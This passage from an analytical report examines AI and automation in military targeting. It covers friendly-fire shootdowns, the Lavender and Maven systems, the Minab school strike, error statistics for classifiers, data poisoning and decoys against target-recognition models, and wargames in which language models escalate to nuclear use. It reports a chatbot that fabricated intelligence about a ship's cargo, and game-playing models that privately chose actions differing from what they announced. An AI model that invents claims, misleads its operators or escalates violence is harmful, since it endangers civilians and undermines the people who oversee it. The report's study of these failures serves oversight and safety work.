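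The Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the IFF system and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both accidents had done what the Army had trained them to do. An Army general who sought help from Hawley's laboratory asked how to keep crews alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Better displays do not solve that problem. In 2017 Hawley still thought the Army had not fully grasped how unsuitable the automatic mode was for the surroundings in which Patriot operated.

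### Friendly fire since 2003

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and fired a second missile that narrowly missed another jet. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The ship had the Aegis automated air-defence system, but its captain decided to fire. He and his crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had attacked the fleet that night.

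TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* details the Navy's investigation. The ship's IFF kept failing, and at times it did not show replies in Mode 5, the successor to the standard that had performed badly in Iraq. The sailors on watch did not know the IFF was down. The data link that shares aircraft positions between units had dropped out repeatedly, a landing helicopter had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

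Investigators still judged the captain's decision wrong, given all the information he had. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises human failings: too little training with the rest of the group, too little cohesion, and a crew that did not challenge the captain forcefully enough. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. But the IFF fault also affected other ships, and the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, so retraining one crew would not have been enough.

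The 2026 Iran war brought a larger loss, though it may not bear on automation. On 2 March three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences. People familiar with the matter then pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a similar Wall Street Journal report. If these later reports are right, a pilot made the mistake, and the incident belongs with older cases of confusion between aircraft.

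A day earlier, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that US and allied forces intercepted most of Iran's attacks but never detected this drone. An automatic mode cannot engage a target that the sensors have not detected.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known reports of AI in ground targeting concern Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

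The officers said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then let staff use the lists without checking the raw intelligence. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking their sex would have missed almost all the men among them.

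Even the 90 per cent figure depends on who counts as a militant. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they trained it partly on data about employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. Anyone who checked the output using an equally loose definition would have counted such people as correctly identified. The officers also said commanders accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A perfect classifier would not have changed that decision about how much harm to allow.

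The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts, people decided whether to strike. The accounts differ on whether those people judged the target or only passed it on. Outsiders cannot settle this without the army's records.

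### Maven and language models in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. The US part, Operation Epic Fury, has been the largest known use of AI in targeting. The Washington Post reported that Maven generated and prioritised targets, according to a summary in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Claude, the language model inside Maven, helped to flag targets.

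The first day's total of 1,000 or more targets grew to 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor. That is roughly 400 a day after the first day, so the opening pace was exceptional even for this war. The totals do not show how many strikes depended on AI. Planners had prepared many targets before the war, and the pace also depended on having enough aircraft and missiles. Cameron Stanley's figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, however, does refer to strikes made with AI, and it comes from the declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic.

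Speed did not end the war. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper had told Washington the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. A slower campaign might have gone no better, but the result weakens the claim that the faster side wins.

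The clearest public example of an error by a language model comes from intelligence work. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot falsely stated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship. The chatbot had fabricated the claim rather than repeated outdated information.

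### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children.

Within two weeks of the strike, a preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school had once been part of the Iranian base next door, and that officers at Central Command had set the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post story, also described a probable intelligence error in the target list.

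In September, Bloomberg News published a fuller account, summarised by Torpey, from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. US databases had listed the compound as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for years. A wall apparently separated the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite picture from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019 an analyst recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never saw the note.

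Targeting staff used a seven-year-old satellite picture that did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. But a picture of that age should date from about 2019, when the school was already visible from above, so the picture's age may not be the whole explanation.

People had chances to catch the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike, and the rules did not require it. The demand for an overwhelming first day also left less time to confirm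 targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding quickly to an attack, especially in a war that one side has chosen to start.

In the officials' account, people trusted AI too much. Staff loaded the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, but the officials could not say why. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. It has since added functions that check for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target, and someone familiar with the work says they have already caught some anomalies.

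Officials describe excessive trust in AI as one failure alongside bad intelligence and old imagery. NDTV's headline goes further and blames an "AI kill chain". The New Indian Express notes that the public reporting does not show that AI independently decided to attack the school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, published before the September account, judged that Claude was unlikely to be the primary cause and that human error was the key factor. An AI ranking may still have moved the site up the target list. The Pentagon's report would be the best evidence on that, but the Pentagon had not released it by 26 November. Officials had planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

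The same kind of error happened before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the CIA mistook the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. US databases still listed the embassy at its old address, and an intelligence officer's doubts about the target did not stop the strike. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what staffs already do.

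Software might also have helped prevent the strike. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. That check would probably have flagged the Minab school. Lewis says militaries seldom ask for such features, so they don't get them.

### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

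In Ukraine, automation has spread furthest on board drones, where AI helps most on the last stretch of the flight. The pilot finds a target on the video and locks on to it, and the drone then steers itself to the target even if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

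Under the US definitions, a drone that homes in on a target its pilot has chosen is a semi-autonomous weapon. A commander still decides whether to attack. But nobody can call the drone back once the link is lost, so the pilot's choice has to remain right for the rest of the flight. That part of the flight usually lasts only seconds, which leaves little time for a civilian to appear.

Software also marks possible targets in drone video, and Russia's V2U drone goes further. Automatic guidance has proved useful in battle in Ukraine, but little is known about how often automatic target recognition picks the wrong target, because neither army publishes error rates for such systems.

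### Machines, people and the division of work

Lavender is missing from the table below because the officers and the army disagree about what the system did.

| Case | Machine | People | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Correct data, but no height on the large screens | Crew reported a climb as a descent | Crew had to work out the key fact by hand |
| Tornado, 2003 | Labelled a jet as a missile | Crew accepted the label | One minute to check, with almost no other source |
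| F/A-18, 2003 | Showed a missile that did not exist | Officer overlooked the automatic mode | An order to prepare also fired the weapon |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and data link kept failing | Captain misjudged, and the crew did not correct him | Watch crew did not know that IFF was down |
| Minab, 2026 | No malfunction established | Staff left a record out of date and ignored warnings | Users expected Maven to catch errors in its data |

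The clearest machine failures are the wrong label on the Tornado, the false track before the F/A-18 was lost, and the chatbot's invented cargo. The decisive mistake on the Vincennes was human. Most of the known mistakes at Minab were also human, unless the Pentagon's report shows otherwise. The F/A-18 is the best example of a failure in how work was divided between an officer and a computer, because each one's actions were reasonable in isolation but together killed a pilot.

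Letting software make the whole decision would probably have prevented only the Vincennes disaster, and only with a well-written rule. It would have made both Patriot accidents in 2003 more likely. At Minab, the software would have used the same false record, and nobody would have had the chance to look up the school.

Requiring a person's approval does not always prevent a mistaken shot either, since Rogers and the captain of the Gettysburg both approved theirs. Each lacked a fact that was already known or recorded aboard his ship. Rogers needed the airliner's height, which was in his ship's computer, and the Gettysburg's captain needed to know that his ship's IFF was unreliable.

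## Errors and escalation when one system directs many weapons

The shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024 each involved one ship or a few batteries. Software that directs weapons across a theatre can repeat one mistake at every launcher it controls. If the enemy has similar software, the two systems may also respond to each other's mistakes before any leader knows about them.

### Why a good classifier can list mostly wrong targets

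Suppose drones photograph 10,000 large vehicles in a region, and 100 of them are missile launchers. A classifier recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It flags 95 launchers and 99 other vehicles, such as buses and milk tankers. It has labelled almost 99 per cent of the vehicles correctly, yet slightly more than half of the vehicles it flagged are not launchers.

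The chance that a flagged vehicle really is a launcher is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

- $b$ is the share of all the vehicles that are launchers, here 0.01.
- $s$ is the share of launchers that the classifier recognises, here 0.95.
- $f$ is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, here 0.01.

The probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher is 0.49, because launchers are rare among the vehicles, just as missiles were rare among the friendly jets over Iraq in 2003. If engineers tested the same classifier on pictures of which half showed launchers, 99 per cent of its flags would be right. A supplier who quoted that figure could mislead a commander, even though the figure would be accurate for the test.

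The list also becomes less accurate as a campaign succeeds. Once strikes have destroyed 80 of the launchers, the classifier flags 19 of the remaining 20, but it still raises 99 false alarms in a new set of pictures with 9,900 other vehicles. A commander who judged the software by its early results would therefore trust it too much later in the campaign.

| Situation | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
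|---|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 20 launchers left | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| 100 launchers, stricter setting | 70 | 10 | 88% |
| 100 launchers, second sensor with unrelated errors | 90 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 launchers, second sensor with partly the same errors | 90 | 50 | 64% |

The stricter setting in the table flags only 0.1 per cent of other vehicles, but it misses 30 launchers. A commander whose bases are under fire may not accept those misses. Checking every flag with a second sensor works better, provided the second sensor makes different mistakes. If half of the wrongly flagged vehicles are lorries carrying long pipes, which look like launchers to both sensors, about 50 lorries stay on the list.

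People can provide the second check. At half an hour each, reviewing the 194 flags from the first day takes 97 hours. That is one shift for about 12 people, a small burden compared with 99 wrong strikes.

### Errors that happen together

If each of a hundred crews makes a serious mistake on 1 per cent of days, together they make about one a day. If their mistakes are independent, they come at different times and places. On more than a third of days no crew makes one, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in ten million.

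Now suppose that all hundred batteries run the same model, and that an unusual condition across the whole theatre makes it fail on one day in 100. The average is still one mistake a day, but a hundred mistakes happen on that one day and none on the other 99.

Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, because batteries in different places see different things. If $n$ batteries each err with probability $p$ on a given day, the variance of the daily total is

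$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two batteries' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, shows roughly how far a day's total tends to be from the average. For the hundred batteries it is about 1 when $\rho$ is 0 and about 10 when $\rho$ is 1. At a correlation of only 0.1 it is already 3.3, so even a weak tendency to fail together makes bad days much worse.

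In defence, unrelated failures do limited harm because one battery can stop a missile that another misses. Suppose a missile has to pass three batteries, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing to recognise it. If their failures are unrelated, the missile gets past all three one time in a thousand. If all three run the same model and so fail on the same missiles, it gets past them one time in ten. In an attack, a hundred wrong strikes in one day would also be much harder to explain to the other side than one a day for a hundred days.

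Human crews don't fail independently either, because they share training, orders and databases. The Army had taught both Patriot crews in 2003 to trust the machine, and the outdated record of the Minab school could have misled any staff that relied on it. But a hundred crews interpreting the same bad guidance will probably vary more than a hundred copies of the same software.

### Enemies, bad data and unfamiliar places

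An error rate from a test describes mistakes that happen by chance, but an enemy can also cause them on purpose. If an enemy adds 300 decoys to the 10,000 vehicles and the classifier mistakes 60 per cent of them for launchers, it will flag 279 wrong objects along with the 95 launchers. Only about a quarter of its list will be right, even though it can still tell launchers from buses as well as before.

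Deception is more rewarding when every battery relies on the same model. A decoy that fools the model works at every battery until somebody changes the model, even if it would not have fooled every crew. If a drone carrying the software crashes more or less intact, enemy engineers can test painted roofs, netting and dummy launchers on it until they find what works, then wait for an important day to use it. They may want to cause false alarms as well as hide launchers, since each false alarm wastes a missile, which might hit a building whose destruction embarrasses the side that fired it.

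An enemy can tamper with training images so that a model learns to overlook a particular marking, a technique known as data poisoning. Sending false reports is simpler. Ukraine's Delta accepts sightings from civilians through a chatbot, which is useful but also lets Russian agents submit false ones. Software that combines several sources can reject a single false report, but it may accept ten false reports that agree.

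A buyer has trouble checking for such problems without knowing how the supplier trained its model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of a congressional audit, the US Air Force told auditors that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics.

Models can also make errors without enemy interference when conditions differ from those in training. The model in Scarlet Dragon did worse when the weather changed, and one trained on pictures of Houston may fail in Russia. The US Army is trying to reduce this problem in its drones' target recognition software. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, engineers train the models on pictures of targets from a range of environments, so that they can find hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions. The engineers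 have also worked with an operational unit to adapt the software, and they plan a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The test should show how the software performs in a desert, but it will provide little evidence about its performance in a forest in winter.

### What testing can show

Statistics puts a floor under the amount of testing that a dangerous system needs. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

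$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so a tester who wants to be 95 per cent confident that failures are rarer than one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials without a single failure. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand clear days on the same range say almost nothing about fog, and a shared failure in fog is the kind that could disable a hundred batteries. Each new version of the model also weakens the old evidence, because a change that helps with tanks may do harm elsewhere.

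Little public information is available on the Pentagon's own testing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed ten Pentagon AI projects in October 2026. Officials said the department had reported 378 AI uses by February, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* lists automatic target recognition among those it examined.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the results of the auditors' survey from June to August 2025. Six of the ten offices had identified risks in using their system in operations. Seven expected to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.

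The three offices that could not promise monitoring are more of a concern than the six that found risks, because monitoring is how anyone would notice that the weather or the enemy had changed and the model had not. Finding risks is not necessarily worrying, since looking for them is part of the job. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage and that the principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding instructions (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

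The office that promotes those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should address the staffing shortage. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That trade-off is reasonable for a program that sorts supply requests, where a mistake does little harm and somebody can fix it, but much less convincing for software that controls a hundred launchers.

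DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, has shrunk too. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, though it had 45 by September. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), citing another GAO review, reports that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished testing or cancellation. But the office also closed two directorates that would have covered a theatre fire control system, one for networks and missile defence and the other for emerging technologies.

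The auditors found no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts, but they concluded that the cuts limit the "depth and breadth" of the office's oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The armed services still have their own test teams, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), so testing continues, but with less oversight from people who do not answer to the service that wants the weapon.

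Outsiders can also see less of the test results. By August 2026 DOT&E had put its collection of public reports behind a login that requires a Defense Department identity card. An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of US weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Members of Congress objected that the law requires publication. The official's concern has some merit, because knowing about a fault that every battery shares would help an enemy, but independent testers would also need to find that fault more than any other.

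### Fixing every battery at once

Critics who warn of shared failure tend to overlook how quickly engineers can correct a shared model. When a fault appears in one of a hundred batteries, they can correct it in all of them, whereas retraining crews is slow and uncertain. Hawley warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, and 11 years later crews were still learning to trust it. By contrast, Palantir added new data checks to Maven within months of the strike on Minab. A shared model also accumulates experience faster, since a hundred batteries encounter a rare problem a hundred times as often as one does.

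Central correction brings these benefits only if somebody notices the fault and engineers have time to repair it. In a bombing campaign that lasts for weeks, a correction on the second day could prevent most of the wrong strikes. A missile raid may be over in ten minutes, too soon for a correction to save the ships under attack. Central correction is therefore least useful in missile defence, where the case for automatic firing is strongest.

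An update can spread a new fault as quickly as it removes an old one. The usual precaution is to install it at a few batteries first and watch them. If 10 of the 100 batteries get the new version and it proves faulty, the other 90 still work as before, but if it is good, those 90 keep the old fault for longer. Another precaution is to run two differently trained models side by side. This costs more and helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, which is doubtful if their makers trained them on the same pictures.

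### Two automated systems facing each other

Paul Scharre warns in *Army of None* that opposing automated systems could drive each other into a "flash war", a fight that neither government chose. He compares this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, and recovered most of the loss within the hour.

In the US regulators' account of that crash, an investment firm used a program to sell a very large number of futures contracts at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly sold them on to each other. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster. Each program worked roughly as its designers intended. The fall in the futures market stopped after an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and the exchanges later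 cancelled the trades with the most extreme prices.

A military version would need a similar loop. Suppose one side fires a single missile, and each side's software then answers every salvo with one $r$ times as large. After $k$ replies, the salvo has $r^k$ missiles. If $r$ is 1.5 and a reply comes every two minutes, the fifteenth reply comes after half an hour and has more than 400 missiles. If $r$ is 0.8, the exchange soon dies out, however fast the replies come. The salvos grow only if $r$ is greater than 1, and faster replies leave leaders less time to step in. Leaders who need half an hour to learn what has happened and order a halt would not stop the two-minute exchange before it reached 400-missile salvos. If staff on each side took an hour to approve a reply, the same leaders could stop the exchange after the first missile.

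Trading programs act within thousandths of a second, but a flash war would probably take minutes or hours, because missiles take time to fly and launchers run out of them. Jamming and cyberattacks could go faster. A war would be harder to stop or reverse than a market crash, because no authority over both armies can pause the fighting as an exchange can pause trading, and nobody can cancel a strike afterwards.

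Purely defensive fire is unlikely to escalate a conflict, because an interceptor that hits a missile harms nobody on the other side. The danger increases when a defensive network can start an attack, as the Army's prototype link from IBCS to long-range weapons could if it fired automatically. A false track like the one that led to the shootdown of a Navy F/A-18 in 2003 could then lead to a strike on the enemy's territory, and the enemy's software would be responding to a real attack.

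### Wargames with people and with models

RAND tested this danger in a game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020). Human players worked through a fictional crisis between China and the United States and its allies, involving autonomous weapons. RAND found that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. It also suggested that machines might be worse than people at understanding signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. The result fits Scharre's fear well and shows that such escalation is plausible, but one scenario played by people can't show how likely it is.

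Most later experiments have put language models in charge. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of invented countries. Each model could negotiate, trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, while another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most models took some. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. The models in both studies are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

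*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 crises, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

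At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

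The accident rule in this game bears most directly on fire control. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the model that had made the choice knew it was an accident. This resembles a false track that launches a real missile. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, an expanded nuclear campaign in one and a final nuclear warning in the other, and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. The accidents removed the last limit GPT-5.2 had tried to keep, though they did not start the crises.

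Another experiment, published six months later, had less alarming results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, repeated each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, but threats and use together made up between 8 and 23 per cent, depending on the model.

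The 95 and 2 per cent results are closer than they look, because the first is a share of games and the second is a share of single answers. A game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, or some 31 choices across the two sides. If each choice independently carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate for any model in the later study, the chance of nuclear use during such a game would be 45 per cent. Differences in design probably explain the rest of the gap. Payne's models played to win against an opponent who was also escalating, and some of their instructions included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. In the later study, models gave a single recommendation and had no game to win.

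Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this inconsistency comes from a randomness setting that operators can turn down. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). That may reflect real differences in doctrine, and the study had no human answers for comparison.

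*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested how the rules of a game affect the likelihood of war. Four models played 320 games, 80 under each set of rules. War broke out in 65 per cent of the basic games and in 81 per cent of those with more than two powers. Letting the models communicate reduced the rate to 42.5 per cent. When the models knew that the game would end after ten rounds, every game ended in war. Game theorists would expect something like this, because a player who knows which round is the last has no future cooperation to protect. The result also fits with Payne's finding on deadlines. The effect of communication suggests that a working line of communication between commanders could matter as much as the choice of software.

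The rates of nuclear use in these games are not estimates of what a theatre fire control system would do. In nearly all the experiments, the models played national leaders. Fire control software matches interceptors to missiles or launchers to targets (the weapon-target assignment problem), and does not assess credibility or decide whether to threaten a city. Most nuclear powers also say that people will keep control of nuclear use.

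The games are more relevant where language models help to run a battle. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that companies are already building, testing or selling agents based on language models to combine data and manage battles. Maven's language models can also suggest courses of action. A model that recommends harsher action when its instructions mention a deadline, or gives a different answer when an officer asks again, could push a staff towards escalation without controlling a launcher. Experimenters could check for this by giving such a model real staff tasks and varying only the deadline.

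None of these experiments connected two opposing fire control systems and let them react to each other at full speed. Such a test would run the actual software in simulation, with false tracks inserted and some data links jammed, and count the shots each side fired before a person stopped the exchange. Repeating it with the connection between defence and counterattack switched off would show how much of the danger comes from that connection. Each military could run the test against a copy of its own system, but would have to guess how the enemy's software responds.

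## The law of war and responsibility for machine-chosen strikes

The law of war has no separate rules for AI. Its general rules on attacks apply to every weapon, and three matter most for a theatre fire control system. States wrote them into the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the substance of these three rules.

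- Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.
- Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
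- Precautions in attack (Article 57) require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit.

Distinction also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Surrender is hard for a machine to recognise, since even governments disagree about the signals. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that the United States and Canada treat a white flag as a request to talk, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender.

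### Returning fire beside a row of houses

Suppose a truck-mounted launcher fires rockets at an army base at two in the morning from a road 30 metres from six houses. A radar locates the launch point, and a network linking the radar to long-range weapons can fire back at once.

| Rule | What software can do | What someone has to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Locate the firing point and compare any picture of the vehicle with known launchers | Whether the evidence is good enough to treat this vehicle as the launcher |
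| Proportionality | Estimate how many people are in the houses, how far the blast reaches and whether the launcher is still there | Whether the harm is excessive for stopping this launcher now |
| Precautions | Check lists of protected sites and find the smallest warhead that would work | Whether there is time for another look, and whether to wait until the launcher leaves the houses |

A rocket launcher is always military equipment, while a hotel or a civilian truck becomes a lawful target only in certain circumstances, such as while soldiers are using it. This makes distinction seem easy for launchers, but Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack. An attacker who knows that launchers are lawful targets may still not know whether the vehicle on the road is a launcher or a lorry.

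Delay affects proportionality as well. Suppose that crews like this one drive off between one and four minutes after firing, with every moment in between equally likely. If people take 90 seconds to check and approve the shot and the rocket flies for a minute, the launcher has a 50 per cent chance of being gone when the rocket lands. If software checks and approves it in 15 seconds, the chance falls to 8 per cent. Both strikes put the same families in the houses at risk, but the slower one has little more than half the expected gain. Faster software can therefore make a strike easier to justify, unless someone would have used the extra time to notice who else was nearby.

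If the software estimates that the strike on the launcher would kill three civilians, whether that is excessive depends on whether the launcher has any rockets left, what it could hit with them, and whether it is one of a hundred launchers or the last one covering a river crossing. A commander can settle part of this in advance, for example by forbidding automatic fire whenever the software expects any civilian deaths, which would prevent an automatic strike here. A looser limit of three deaths per launcher would allow the same number of deaths whether the launcher was loaded or empty.

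*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes a tension between the vagueness of targeting law and AI's need for clear parameters. Language models have eased it somewhat, because they can assess descriptions written in words rather than numbers. But some models gave different answers when researchers repeated the same question about a nuclear crisis, which would be a serious fault in software used for life-and-death judgements.

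Precautions must be feasible, meaning practicable in the circumstances, including the military situation. In the Lieber Institute's second article on counterfire, Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer, argues that the law allows fewer checks when a unit has to return fire within minutes than when it plans a strike in advance. Commanders must also assess the available information in good faith, and AI increases the amount available. If software could compare the firing point with a map of schools in two seconds, a commander who never learned to use it might fail in that duty.

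Ezekannagha also wants operators to be able to change a fire command. If the software proposes six rockets and the officer can only accept or refuse, the software in effect determines how much force is used. The ICRC adds that an army cannot use the speed of its automatic system to excuse a missing check if it could feasibly have used another weapon that allowed the check. In this example, feasibility probably depends on whether a drone is already overhead.

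### Whether the law requires a human decision

The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. It relies partly on the wording of Article 57, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In its view, a commander may make the judgement beforehand, without approving every shot, but must be satisfied that any strike the system could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the system is active.

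Eric Talbot Jensen argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that the law does not require human judgement in targeting. In his view, Article 57 prescribes an analysis, which a machine may one day do as well as a person or better. He quotes Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel in 2019, who said that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Jensen would hold autonomous weapons to the best possible application of the rules, even if no human could match it.

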